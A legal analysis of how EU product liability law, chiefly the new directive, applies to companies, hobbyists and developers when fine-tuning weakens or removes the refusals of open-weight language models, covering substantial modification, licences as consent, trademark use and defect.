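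Becoming a provider under the AI Act also has a different effect from becoming a manufacturer under the directive. When a high-risk system gets a new provider, the initial provider loses that role for the modified system. Under the directive, as Wagner notes, the original manufacturer remains liable for defects that existed when it first marketed the product, so the modifier is an additional defendant. Hacker and Holweg themselves accept that a fine-tuner could be a manufacturer under the directive without being a provider under the AI Act. That position is sensible but hard to reconcile with a strict one-to-one match between the two roles.

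Wagner proposes a much lower threshold. Under the 1985 directive, he explains, a person who reconditioned a product was liable only if the work was so fundamental that it created a new product. National law dealt with lesser changes. Wagner reads the new Article 8(2) together with the exemption for unaffected parts, and concludes that any modification affecting the safety features of at least one part should count as substantial. He argues that product liability should place the cost of a defect on whoever controlled the risk. He would not extend liability to a refurbisher who leaves the safety features unchanged, although the European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has taken the opposite view.

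On Wagner's reading, both companies in the four cases have substantially modified the model, however much computing power they used, because refusals are safety features. This reading is simple and close to Recital 39, but it gives no effect to the article's requirement that the original manufacturer did not foresee the change. It could also cover much ordinary fine-tuning, since even harmless data tends to weaken refusals. A company whose model lost only a few refusals could become a manufacturer, though it would be liable only if the model was defective and the defect caused the harm.

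### Changes that the developer foresaw

Under the General Product Safety Regulation, the AI Act and the directive's fallback test, a change is not substantial if the original maker foresaw it in its assessment. But a competent developer of open-weight models will foresee that people may remove the safeguards, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. If a developer predicts in its risk assessment that some users will fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, then the law, read literally, does not treat that change as substantial, and the fine-tuner does not become a manufacturer by making it.

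This would have strange results, because the fine-tuner's liability would depend on a document that it did not write and may never have seen. Fine-tuners would have more protection from liability if the developer had been thorough. Developers are also more likely to predict deliberate removal than the accidental effect of a particular customer-service dataset. A company that acted deliberately might therefore avoid manufacturer status under Article 8(2), while one that acted carelessly did not.

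The literal reading could also discourage honest risk assessment. Schnurr observed that vendors of high-risk systems benefit from defining their initial assessment broadly. A developer that wants fine-tuners to share its liability has the opposite incentive and might write as little as possible about what fine-tuning can do.

Excluding some foreseen changes makes sense. If a manufacturer designs a bicycle to take a stronger battery and checks that it remains safe, a shop that fits the battery has not created a new product, because the manufacturer has already taken responsibility for the upgraded version.

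That reason supports a narrower reading, under which an assessment foresees a change only if the manufacturer examined the product in its altered state and dealt with the resulting risks. A developer that predicts the removal of refusals, but cannot prevent it or make the altered model safe, has not done this. Article 9(2) of the General Product Safety Regulation offers some support for this reading. It requires a manufacturer's documentation to describe, where the possible risks make it appropriate, both the risks and the solutions adopted to eliminate or reduce them. Predicting a risk without adopting a solution completes only part of such an analysis.

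A fine-tuner would reply that lawmakers wrote "foreseen", not "covered" or "approved", and used the same idea in several laws. It could add that businesses need to know their legal position, and that courts should not rewrite a definition because its results are inconvenient. These are serious arguments, but the literal reading does not give businesses much certainty either, because a fine-tuner usually cannot inspect the developer's full assessment.

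Another reply to the fine-tuner is that a general warning that fine-tuning can affect safety may not be specific enough, because Article 13(3) refers to the manner in which the product changed. The developer might have foreseen weaker refusals in general without foreseeing that customer-service data would make the model give dangerous medical advice. This argument could work against the careless company, but it is weaker against the deliberate company, which did exactly what the developer predicted.

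Some developers may also have no initial risk assessment in the legal sense. A manufacturer must prepare one if the General Product Safety Regulation's duties apply, but a developer outside those rules might publish only a model card. Published research on fine-tuning could not substitute for the assessment, because the tests refer to what the original maker assessed, not to what experts know. A fine-tuner could argue that the model card serves the same purpose. If a court disagreed, the change would not have been foreseen in any initial assessment.

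Even if an assessment exists, the victim may struggle to get it. The directive allows courts to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A victim who sues only the fine-tuner may therefore have to rely on national law to get the developer's documents.

The narrower reading fits the directive's purpose better. Recital 39 makes the modifier liable because that person is responsible for the modified product's compliance with safety requirements, and a developer's prediction does not make the altered model safer. Under the literal reading, the victim could still sue the developer for releasing a model whose safeguards it knew others would remove. But if the developer proved that the original model was not defective, the victim might have no claim under the directive for harm caused by a change the developer had expected. No court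 has yet decided which reading is correct.

### Becoming a manufacturer under Article 8(2)

Article 8(2) applies to a person or company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially or puts it into commercial use. The modification does not by itself make anyone liable. Control includes consent to the modification, which raises the separate question of whether an open licence counts as consent.

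The article covers "any natural or legal person", but Wagner explains that private individuals usually fall outside it because they are not acting in the course of a commercial activity. For example, someone who turns their pickup truck into a sports car in their leisure time and then sells it can be liable only under national law, while a professional car tuner who does the same work is liable under the directive.

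A company that sells a chatbot under its own name may be liable even if Article 8(2) does not apply. Article 4(10) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or who presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. The careless company made its chatbot by combining a model with other software, so it is the chatbot's manufacturer even if its fine-tuning was trivial. The dispute over foreseen changes would therefore matter much less to the company's victim.

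Article 8(2) matters more when a business sells altered weights without presenting them as its own product. For example, a firm might remove the refusals from a well-known developer's model and offer it under the developer's name. Article 8(2) would be unnecessary if every change counted as developing a product, which weakens any argument by a victim that fine-tuning is development. Recital 39 also excludes liability for businesses whose work falls short of a substantial modification. If the firm's changes fall short, it might be only a distributor, which can avoid liability by promptly naming a responsible business in the EU or its own supplier.

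### Unaffected parts and shared weights

Under Article 11(1)(g), a modifier who is liable under Article 8(2) can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A garage that tunes a car's engine is not liable for a fault in the original brakes if it can prove that its work did not affect them. The careless company could not use this exemption if it was liable as the chatbot's manufacturer, because the exemption applies only to modifiers.

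A similar rule in the General Product Safety Regulation gives a modifier the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the entire product if the modification affects the product's safety. But a modification is substantial only if it affects safety, so read literally, the rule would always make the modifier responsible for the whole product. The European Commission instead asks whether the change affects the product as a whole, and expects the modifier to show that it does not.

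It is hard to identify separate parts in a set of weights. A car's brakes are a distinct assembly, but no group of weights in a model serves only to refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary fine-tuning can slightly change weights throughout the file. If "part" means a physical or digital section of the product, the modifier will rarely be able to prove that its work did not affect the relevant part.

Some fine-tuning methods keep the change separate. Low-rank adaptation, a common one, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. A fine-tuner could call these numbers the modified part and the original file the unaffected part. But the model uses both to produce each answer, so the added numbers can change behaviour that previously depended on the original weights alone.

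A more practical approach would treat a behaviour as a "part of the product". The fine-tuner could give the original and altered models the same request many times and compare the answers. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model for this kind of comparison, and anyone can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model. If the original model gave the same dangerous answer just as often, that would be good evidence that the modification did not affect the defect. A court would still have to accept this reading, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

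The fine-tuner could also argue that the defect is the dangerous knowledge the developer put into the model, which the fine-tuning left unchanged. This argument is unlikely to succeed in the four cases, because the original model refused and the injury would not have happened if the fine-tuned model had refused too. It might succeed if the original refusals were so weak that the same request often got through.

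Other components are easier to separate. If a company fine-tunes a model inside an existing app and an old fault in the app's payment or login software hurts a user, the company could probably show that its work was unrelated to the fault.

### The new ten-year period

The directive normally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after the product goes on the market, unless the victim has already sued. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Under Article 17(1)(b), the period for a substantially modified product starts when someone supplies it or puts it into service after the modification.

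Suppose a developer publishes a model in January 2027 and a firm starts selling a substantially modified version in January 2035. If the modified version injures someone in 2038, the victim is too late to sue the developer under the directive, but the ten-year limit for suing the firm runs until January 2045. A separate three-year limit starts when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If the change was not substantial, the firm could argue that it was only reselling the 2027 product and that the claim expired in January 2037.

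Under Recital 40, a substantial modification made by a software update counts as a new supply when the change is made. A company that repeatedly fine-tunes a chatbot already in use could therefore start a new period with each substantial change.

The starting date also depends on whether each download is a separate product, which is unsettled. Under the European Commission's product safety guidelines, each unit of a product has its own date of marketing, which somewhat supports starting the period with each download from the supplier.

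### The test in the four cases

**The careless company** is liable as the chatbot's manufacturer if the chatbot was defective and the defect caused the injury. The company's failure to notice the weakened refusals does not matter, because none of the tests depends on intention. If a victim relied on Article 8(2) instead, the increased risk would probably satisfy Article 13(3) of the General Product Safety Regulation, unless the developer had foreseen the change in its assessment. Wagner's reading leads to the same result even if the developer had foreseen the change. Under Hacker and Holweg's approach, the result depends on whether a scan of the fine-tuning would have revealed a major risk.

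The company that deliberately altered the model has made a substantial modification under both Wagner's reading and Hacker and Holweg's. Its best defence is that the developer predicted exactly this change. That defence would help little if the company sold the altered model under its own name, because it would then be a manufacturer under Article 4(10) regardless. If it kept the developer's name on the model, the outcome could depend on what "foreseen" means.

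The hobbyist may have made an equally dangerous change, and cannot rely on the consumer exception in Article 13(3) if the purpose was to share the altered model. But the hobbyist does not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), because the free upload has no commercial purpose. The stranger who downloads and uses the file does not become a manufacturer either, because they have not modified it.

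**The private user** changes the model for personal use, so Article 13(3) does not treat the change as substantial. The fallback test has no such exception, but the result is the same because the private user never supplies the model or puts it into commercial use. The exception could also protect a specialist paid by the private user to remove the model's refusals, because the specialist would be making the change on a consumer's behalf and for that consumer's own use.

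## Whether an open licence puts fine-tuning within the developer's control

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union directive, a fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer only if it modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" someone else making it, even if the manufacturer has no practical control over weights that others have downloaded. Open-weight licences usually permit modification, so a victim could argue that the developer consented to the fine-tuning and is liable for the harm it caused. This argument works only against a developer that released its model commercially, because the directive does not cover non-commercial open-source releases.

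### From permission to liability

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. A developer whose published model refused dangerous requests would rely on this later-defect defence, which is in Article 11(1)(c). A claimant could try to defeat it in six steps:

1. The developer manufactured the original model and placed it on the market.
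2. The developer's licence allows anyone to modify the weights.
3. Allowing a modification means authorising it or consenting to it.
4. The fine-tuning therefore took place within the developer's control, which Article 4(5) expressly extends to substantial modifications.
5. The fine-tuning was a substantial modification, and it made the model defective.
6. Under Article 11(2)(d), a manufacturer cannot use the later-defect defence if the defect is due to a substantial modification within its control.

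The third step is the most doubtful, but the fifth may also fail, because the change may not count as substantial if the developer foresaw in its risk assessment that fine-tuning could remove the model's refusals. Article 11(2)(d) would then not apply.

Wagner would make the fifth step easier. He points out that control covers any modification, while Article 11(2)(d) mentions only substantial ones, and he would resolve the conflict by making manufacturers liable for every third-party modification they authorised or consented to. His example is a large carmaker that is liable for defects caused by its associated tuning specialists. A claimant could also use Article 11(2)(b), which removes the defence for defects due to software within the manufacturer's control. Under Recital 50, this includes software supplied by a third party with the manufacturer's consent, and many licences let fine-tuners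 distribute altered weights.

The developer could argue that a substantially modified model is a new product, which the fine-tuner placed on the market. Article 11(1)(a) protects a manufacturer that did not place the product on the market, and Article 11(2) leaves that defence intact. But if this argument always succeeded, Article 11(2)(d) would apply only to products that the original manufacturer had modified and supplied itself. Lawmakers probably intended it to apply more widely, because the definition of control expressly includes modifications by third parties.

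### Recital 18 and the meaning of consent

Recital 18 gives the developer some help, because under it a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component or service merely by making integration technically possible, failing to prohibit it or recommending certain brands. Publishing weights makes fine-tuning technically possible, and publishing tutorials is rather like recommending a brand. Meta, for instance, directs developers to examples of how to fine-tune its Llama models.

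However, Recital 18 concerns components and related services, not modifications. A claimant could argue that lawmakers knew how to limit the meaning of consent and chose to do so only for components. But the structure of Article 4(5) supports the developer. The words "authorises or consents to" appear once and introduce the rules on both components and modifications, so they should have the same meaning in both.

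Even then, Recital 18 does not settle the question, because an open licence gives written permission to fine-tune rather than just not prohibiting it. The developer's best response is that people may need a licence to alter a model because the developer may hold copyright or other rights in it, which has little to do with safety. The owner of a car, by contrast, can usually fit a different engine without asking the carmaker. If granting the licence amounted to control, a software developer would be liable for strangers' alterations when a carmaker would not be.

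A claimant could reply that developers choose to give this permission and benefit from it. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), an announcement of new open-weight models, highlights more than 400 million downloads of the Gemma family and over 100,000 variants that other people have built.

### General permission and approval of a particular change

The same figures support the developer on another point, since Google could not have examined each of those variants. The directive's examples of consent are more specific than an open licence. In Recital 50, a manufacturer presents a television as including a video application, which the buyer downloads from another company's website. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the application because it made the application part of what it sold. Wagner writes that the similar condition for components requires the manufacturer's "knowledge and consent". The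 developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know that a particular fine-tuner exists.

But Article 4(5) does not limit authorisation to individual approvals, and businesses often authorise a class of acts in advance. A rule that required individual approval could also reward developers for not finding out what fine-tuners do. Under such a rule, a carmaker that carefully approved three tuning firms would be liable for their work, while one that invited every garage to tune its cars would not be.

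A court could take a middle course and treat the developer as consenting to the kinds of change it specifically encouraged. Meta's help page, for example, allows developers to fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't officially support, provided they follow the licence and the use policy. If a company did this and the model stopped refusing dangerous requests in the new language, the help page would be better evidence of Meta's consent than a general right to modify.

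Wagner argues that liability should follow control over the risk. This supports a narrow meaning of consent, because the developer cannot inspect, stop or reverse a stranger's fine-tuning. He also argues that manufacturers are liable for every modification they authorised, which helps the claimant only if a general licence counts as authorisation. His carmaker example does not show that a general licence is enough, because the carmaker has an existing relationship with its tuners.

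### Permissive and restricted licences

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are standard permissive licences that developers borrowed from ordinary software. Both let anyone modify and redistribute the material, and neither lists forbidden uses. Other developers, including Meta for Llama and Google for its earlier Gemma models, have written their own restrictive licences.

| Term | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 |
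|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to modify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrictions on harmful use | None | Yes, including a ban on intentionally removing safety measures | Yes, and fine-tuners must pass them on to later users |
| Notice that files have changed | Required | Not required | Required |
| Developer's name on altered models | No trademark licence, except to describe origin | Model names must begin with "Llama" | No trademark licence |

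Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets users modify the model but requires them to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". It would therefore be hard to find that Meta consented to fine-tuning intended to circumvent or remove them.

The ban on removing safeguards is evidence of what the developer agreed to. A claimant might call it an empty formality, since Meta knows that some people will ignore it, but expecting someone to do something is different from consenting to it. The claimant could also cite Article 15, the directive's rule against contractual exclusions of liability, but the ban does not exclude liability.

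The ban covers only intentional removal, so it helps the developer less when a company weakens the refusals by accident. The developer could instead permit modification only if the company tests the altered model's refusals before supplying it. A company that skipped the tests would then be acting without permission. However, the model might no longer qualify as open source under this condition.

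Meta can also terminate the licence of a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. If Meta learned that a company had removed the model's refusals and did nothing, a claimant could argue that Meta had consented. That argument seems weak, because under Recital 18 failing to prohibit something is not enough to count as consent. The claimant's case would be stronger if Meta had promoted the altered model.

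Some fine-tuners do not have the developer's permission. Meta's policy withholds the right to modify Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies based there. A German company that fine-tuned one could not claim Meta's authorisation, but an American company could fine-tune the same model with permission and sell the resulting chatbot in Germany.

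Both developers have recently used more permissive terms. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and in August 2026 Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model under the same licence, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the change from the "janky Llama licenses of old". The new terms make the models easier to use, but the developer can no longer argue that its licence prohibited removing safeguards.

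### Updates to downloaded copies

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer also has control, regardless of consent, if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". Recital 19 confirms that this control can continue after the product goes on the market. A developer can always publish new weights, and in the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the earlier Gemma models, Google reserves the right to update those models. A claimant could argue that being able to publish new weights is enough, because the definition concerns the ability to supply an update, and many ordinary programs also leave installation to the user.

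For a downloaded model, though, new weights are closer to a replacement product than an update. The developer has no connection to the computers that run the copies. Even a fine-tuner willing to adopt the new version would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights, which might weaken the refusals again. If an application automatically fetched the latest weights from the developer's page, the developer would have more control, because it could then change the model people were using.

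Google also reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" if someone breaks its terms. It could do this for a model on its own servers, but has no obvious way to do so for a copy on someone else's computer. Even if it could, Article 4(5) does not mention a power to restrict use.

Even if the ability to publish updates kept the original model within the developer's control, it should not bring every third party's modification within that control. Many carmakers can send software updates to cars they have sold. If that ability were enough, an independent garage could never modify such a car outside the manufacturer's control, and Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to connected products. It makes more sense to judge a third party's modification by whether the manufacturer consented to it.

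Updates could still matter, because under Article 11(2)(c) a manufacturer loses the later-defect defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within its control. Recital 51 explains this rule mainly in terms of security vulnerabilities and excludes cases where the owner fails to install an available update. It adds that the directive creates no obligation to provide updates, but Wagner thinks the threat of liability creates one in practice.

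Suppose a developer discovers that routine fine-tuning destroys its model's refusals but doesn't publish a more robust version it has. The careless company might have switched to that version, so its victim could try to use this rule, but the deliberate company would have had no interest in switching.

### The developer's name on a fine-tuned model

A developer can also become liable because its name is on the altered model. Article 4(10) treats a company that puts its name or trademark on a product as the manufacturer, and Recital 36 extends this to a company that authorises someone else to do so. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted similar wording in the 1985 directive broadly.

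The CJEU's *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022) concerned a coffee machine that caused a fire. A Philips subsidiary had made the machine, which carried the Philips and Saeco logos, both trademarks of the parent company. An insurer that had compensated the consumer sued the parent company, which argued that it was not the producer. The court held that a company counts as a producer if it puts its name on a product or authorises someone else to, even if it does not present itself as the producer in any other way. It reasoned that the company's liability is justified because it uses its reputation to make the product more attractive. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says companies will no longer be able to avoid liability by naming the actual manufacturer alongside the brand, as they had often tried to do.

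In *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024), the CJEU extended the rule. Ford Italia distributed a car made by a German company in the same group, and its airbag failed in a crash. Ford Italia had not put the Ford name on the car, but the court treated it as a producer because its own name included the manufacturer's trademark. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in *The Product Supplier as a “Producer” under the EU Product Liability Directive*, expects the decision to remain relevant under the new directive, including for software suppliers that share a developer's branding. Such suppliers could include a developer's national sales company.

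The Llama licence directly raises the Philips problem. Anyone who distributes a model fine-tuned from Llama must begin its name with "Llama". Meta licenses the trademark for this purpose and keeps any resulting goodwill. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same terms.

If the careless company distributed its altered model as "Llama-Helpdesk", a claimant could argue that Meta had authorised the use of its trademark on the model and was therefore the model's manufacturer. The claimant would not need to prove that Meta consented to the particular fine-tuning. The later-defect defence would not help Meta, because the altered model was already dangerous when the company first supplied it.

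Meta could answer that the name only describes where the model came from, like a laptop sticker that identifies the processor's maker. It could also point out that the brand owner and the manufacturer belonged to the same corporate group in both cases, whereas Meta may never have heard of the fine-tuner. It could also rely on Article 11(1)(a), because it did not place the altered model on the market. Philips argued that nobody had shown it marketed the coffee machine, but the court considered this only when deciding whether to hear the case.

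These are reasonable distinctions, but in *Philips* the court refused to add conditions that the legislation did not contain. Bird & Bird, another law firm, applies the ruling to brand licensing generally and advises brand owners to set quality standards and carry out inspections. Meta cannot realistically inspect every model that its standard licence requires people to name after Llama.

The argument is weaker if the name appears only on a related web page. The company could sell its chatbot under an unrelated name and put the required phrase "Built with Llama" in the documentation. That phrase identifies a component of the chatbot rather than its maker. The claimant might still sue Meta as the manufacturer of a defective component if the fine-tuned model inside the chatbot had a Llama name.

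Apache 2.0 and the older Gemma terms carry less of this risk because they do not require altered models to use the developer's name. Switching from a Llama-style licence to Apache 2.0 therefore weakens claimants' argument about the use of the developer's name, but it strengthens their argument that the developer consented to deliberate changes.

### The careless company and the deliberate company

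The careless company is liable for a defective chatbot whatever the model's licence, but the licence affects whether the victim can also claim from the developer for the model's lost refusals. If general permission to modify the model counts as consent, the developer could lose the later-defect defence under either Apache 2.0 or the Llama licence, since neither prohibits accidentally weakening the refusals. If general permission does not count, the developer keeps the defence for its original model, but a Llama-style naming rule might still make the developer the manufacturer of the altered model.

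The licence makes more difference for the company that removed the refusals deliberately. The Llama terms did not permit the company to remove them, so the modification was outside Meta's control. Meta could use the later-defect defence, and Article 8(2) could apply to the company. Even if the company named its model after Llama, Meta could argue that it had not authorised the name for this purpose. Meta's policy also forbids users from presenting the output of tools designed for harmful conduct as associated with Meta or Llama 4.

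Apache 2.0 does not prohibit the removal. If general permission counts as consent, the developer could be liable for a change it never wanted, and Article 8(2) would not apply to the company that made the change. If that company also kept the developer's name on the model, the company might count only as a distributor, and the victim's main claim under the directive would be against the developer.

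That result would conflict with Recital 39, which makes the person who substantially modifies a product responsible for its safety. A court could avoid the conflict by requiring consent to the particular change, or at least to that kind of change. This is the better reading for deliberate removal, because a developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has not consented to the removal of those refusals merely by using a standard licence. It is harder to apply to the careless company, which did the ordinary business fine-tuning that developers publish open weights to encourage.

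## Defects and foreseeable misuse under the directive

A developer that never consented to a fine-tuner's change can still be liable if its own model was already defective when it was released. In the hobbyist's and the private user's cases, this is the victim's only claim under the directive. Since the published model refused dangerous requests, the victim would have to argue that it was defective because anyone could easily remove those refusals.

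### How Article 7 defines a defect

Under Article 7 of the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Under Recital 30, the test is objective and depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, so neither the victim's own expectations nor an expert's low opinion of refusal training is decisive. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the nine listed in Article 7(2).

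Where a specific law sets safety requirements, a breach of them is the simplest argument that a product is defective. A robot arm may breach the Machinery Regulation's rules on tampering if its only speed limit is in weights that the customer can retrain. It would then lack the safety that EU law requires. But no EU rule clearly requires the developer of an ordinary chat model to make its refusals hard to remove. Wagner adds that a broken rule should matter only if it was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Under that test, breaking emissions limits does not make a diesel car defective in a claim over a road accident, and lacking a copyright policy does not make a model defective in a claim over dangerous advice.

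A developer could comply with every applicable rule and still release a defective model. Article 11(1)(d) exempts a manufacturer from liability only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect, and no law requires weak refusals.

Article 7(2)(c) makes the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release a factor in assessing defectiveness. An open-weight model doesn't learn by itself, but its developer published it in a form that others can retrain. Recital 32 refers to a legitimate expectation that software designers prevent "hazardous product behaviour", and it keeps manufacturers liable for products that can develop unexpected behaviour. The careless company's chatbot fits that description fairly well, because it lost its refusals although nobody wanted it to, but the deliberate company's model does not, because it does what the company intended.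 In both cases the developer could object that the factor concerns products that change on their own.

Another factor, in Article 7(2)(i), applies to products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. Suppose the developer also publishes a small filter model whose only purpose is to block dangerous requests. If the careless company adds the filter to its chatbot and an obviously dangerous request gets through, that failure counts towards a finding that the filter is defective. This factor doesn't apply to a general chat model, because the model exists to answer questions and its refusals are a safety feature, like a car's brakes. The filter also hasn't failed in its purpose if a hobbyist deletes it.

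German courts had reached a similar position on protective products under general tort law. AXA's *Ratgeber Produkthaftplicht*, an insurer's guide to product liability, describes a fruit grower whose crop suffered because the fungicide Derosal did not work. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the maker of a merely ineffective product can be liable if the user relied on it and went without an effective one. The chatbot's injured customer could make a similar argument if the company had skipped other safeguards because it trusted the filter.

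Later events carry less weight. If the developer withdraws its model from a hosting site after reports of misuse, a court must consider the withdrawal, but under Recital 34 it does not create a presumption of defect. Article 7(3) also prevents a court from finding a defect solely because a better product exists or appears later, such as a more tamper-resistant model from the same developer.

### What counts as foreseeable misuse

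Courts must also consider a product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The directive's articles do not define this phrase, and two recitals describe it differently.

Under Recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator losing concentration or the predictable behaviour of groups like children. Recital 46 says foreseeable use covers the use the manufacturer intended, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and any use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Recital 46 explains a presumption that applies after an obvious malfunction, so it does not directly govern Article 7, but a court would have good reason to give foreseeable use the same meaning there.

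Ordinary fine-tuning falls within both descriptions. It is lawful and predictable, and developers often publish instructions for it, so the careless company may not have misused the model. The company's failure to test the model's refusals after fine-tuning resembles the operator's lapse of concentration.

Deliberate removal of a model's refusals is harder to classify because people do it for different reasons. A security researcher may want a model that will analyse malicious code, and a poisons clinic may want one that will discuss lethal doses. Those uses are lawful and predictable, and a court could well find them reasonable. It is also predictable that someone will remove the refusals in order to plan a poisoning, but that misuse is unlawful and hardly anyone would call it "not unreasonable".

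The result may depend on which act the court treats as the use. The hobbyist's retraining and upload may be lawful even if a stranger downloads the file and commits a crime with it. When that crime causes the injury, it seems more natural to treat the stranger's act as the use, which puts it outside Recital 46. If the stranger instead follows the model's instructions for a home chemistry experiment and accidentally injures a neighbour, the use could be lawful and is certainly predictable.

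Criminal use can be relevant even if it is not "foreseeable use", because Article 7 requires the court to consider all the circumstances. Under Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, even though the people who exploit such vulnerabilities are usually criminals. Manufacturers therefore cannot ignore a danger just because it arises only when someone breaks the law. Developers also train models to refuse requests partly because some users have harmful aims, so if courts disregarded all criminal use, whether a model had refusals would matter little to much of the analysis.

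The developer can answer that a hacker attacks a product someone else is using, and that user is entitled to protection, whereas a fine-tuner changes their own copy. People expect a kitchen knife to be sharp, and the fact that its owner can stab someone with it does not make it defective. The argument is strong when the fine-tuner or a later user intends a crime. It does not help with the careless company, which wanted the safeguards to keep working.

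### Third-party acts once a defect exists

If the court finds a defect in the original model, the fine-tuner's misconduct does little to help the developer defend against the victim's claim. Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act or omission both cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

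Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusals from a developer's open-weight model, and a stranger uses the altered model to injure someone. If a court finds that the original weights were defective because the refusals were too easy to remove, and that this defect was a cause of the injury, the developer owes the victim full compensation, even if the hobbyist and the stranger behaved far worse. National law determines whether the developer can recover a share from them.

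If the court finds no defect, Article 13(1) does not apply, and the developer owes the victim nothing under the directive. The court cannot order the developer to pay a fifth of the damages because it was a fifth to blame. The finding of defect therefore decides most of the dispute, although the victim must also prove causation. A judge who thinks it unfair to hold a developer fully liable for a stranger's crime has a reason to make a defect harder to prove.

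A claimant cannot use Article 13(1) to prove that a model is defective. Recital 55 applies "where a product is defective", for instance because a vulnerability makes it less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court must therefore decide how much resistance to fine-tuning the public is entitled to expect before it can disregard the fine-tuner's share of the blame.

By contrast, Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim is at fault. A customer who followed the careless company's chatbot despite plain signs that its advice was dangerous could lose part of the claim. A person who removed a model's refusals and was then injured while following its instructions might receive nothing. In the private user's case the victim is someone else, so this rule normally does not reduce the developer's liability.

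### Public expectations and the weighing of risk and benefit

The "entitled to expect" standard does not specify how hard it should be to remove a model's refusals. A developer could argue that nobody expects software to keep its original behaviour after someone else has rewritten it. A claimant could reply that the public includes bystanders who never chose to use the model, and that they expect a company not to publish a model that anyone can alter to provide dangerous help. Recital 30 supports higher expectations for products that carry an especially high risk of harm, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and highly capable models might belong in the same category.

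Wagner doubts that courts can settle such questions by looking to expectations. Ordinary people have no specific expectations about most products, and if the expectation is "objective", the court must still decide which precautions the public is entitled to. He argues that courts must compare the cost of a safety measure with the reduction in risk it would bring, as courts in most American states do. Germany's Federal Court of Justice takes this approach to design defects. France's Cour de cassation has rejected it for medicines, so courts in different countries could reach different results on the same model.

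DGUV's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a bulletin from Germany's statutory accident insurers, covers a Federal Court of Justice judgment on design defects. The driver of a BMW alleged that two side airbags had gone off when he hit a pothole or swerved onto the verge, injuring his carotid artery and causing a stroke. The lower court found no design defect because the available improvements were expensive and went beyond the state of the art. An expert had reported that ultrasonic sensors around the car could prevent false triggering. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the decision and sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined whether BMW should have used them.

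The judgment applied the German law that implemented the 1985 directive, but its reasoning could carry over to the similar wording of Article 7. A manufacturer must take the precautions that are technically possible when it markets the product and that it can reasonably be expected to take. A safer design counts as possible only once it is ready for series production, so a manufacturer need not adopt one that is still being developed or tested. The court judges what is reasonable by considering the size of the danger, production costs, consumer habits and the effect on sales. It demands more when life and health are at stake than when only property is.

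This approach separates two complaints about an open-weight model. The first is that its refusals were too easy to train away. The claimant would struggle to show that a better design was ready for use, since no published method has protected refusals against a full-strength attack while keeping the model useful. The second is that the model contained rare and dangerous biological knowledge that the developer could have filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with little extra compute, although only in fairly small models. A court might regard filtering as ready for use, since OpenAI has already filtered such data for a commercial release, or it might regard the mixed results as a sign that the method is still being tested.

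A developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors take no better precautions. The German court distinguished the state of the art from what an industry usually does, because a whole industry can lag behind what is technically possible.

Even if no safer design was ready, the claimant could argue that the developer should not have released the model at all. The court in the airbag case held that when a risk is unavoidable, a judge must weigh its nature, extent and likelihood against the product's benefits to decide whether the manufacturer should have marketed the product. For a model, the benefits include the research and local adaptations that open weights allow. The developer could also argue that its release increased the danger very little, because thousands of models with disabled safeguards were already available. That argument would be convincing for a model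 of ordinary ability, but much less so for one with a dangerous capability that no earlier open model had.

A claimant might also argue that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers. The developer would answer that hosted access is a different product, because people choose open weights to run and change the model themselves. The German test of a safer alternative does not settle how different the alternative may be, but the claimant's argument can also be considered under the broader question of whether the product should have been marketed at all.

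Recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective without proof of a fault in that particular unit if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A later claimant could therefore argue that a finding of defect in one copy of a weights file applies to every exact copy.

### Warnings and the German misuse cases

A developer cannot make a defective model safe by publishing a warning with it. Recital 31 rules this out and adds that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The Austrian Supreme Court (OGH) likewise held in 2000 that a manufacturer may not substitute warnings for a feasible and reasonable design measure. If a developer could have filtered out dangerous knowledge at modest cost, a model-card warning about the risks of fine-tuning would not be enough.

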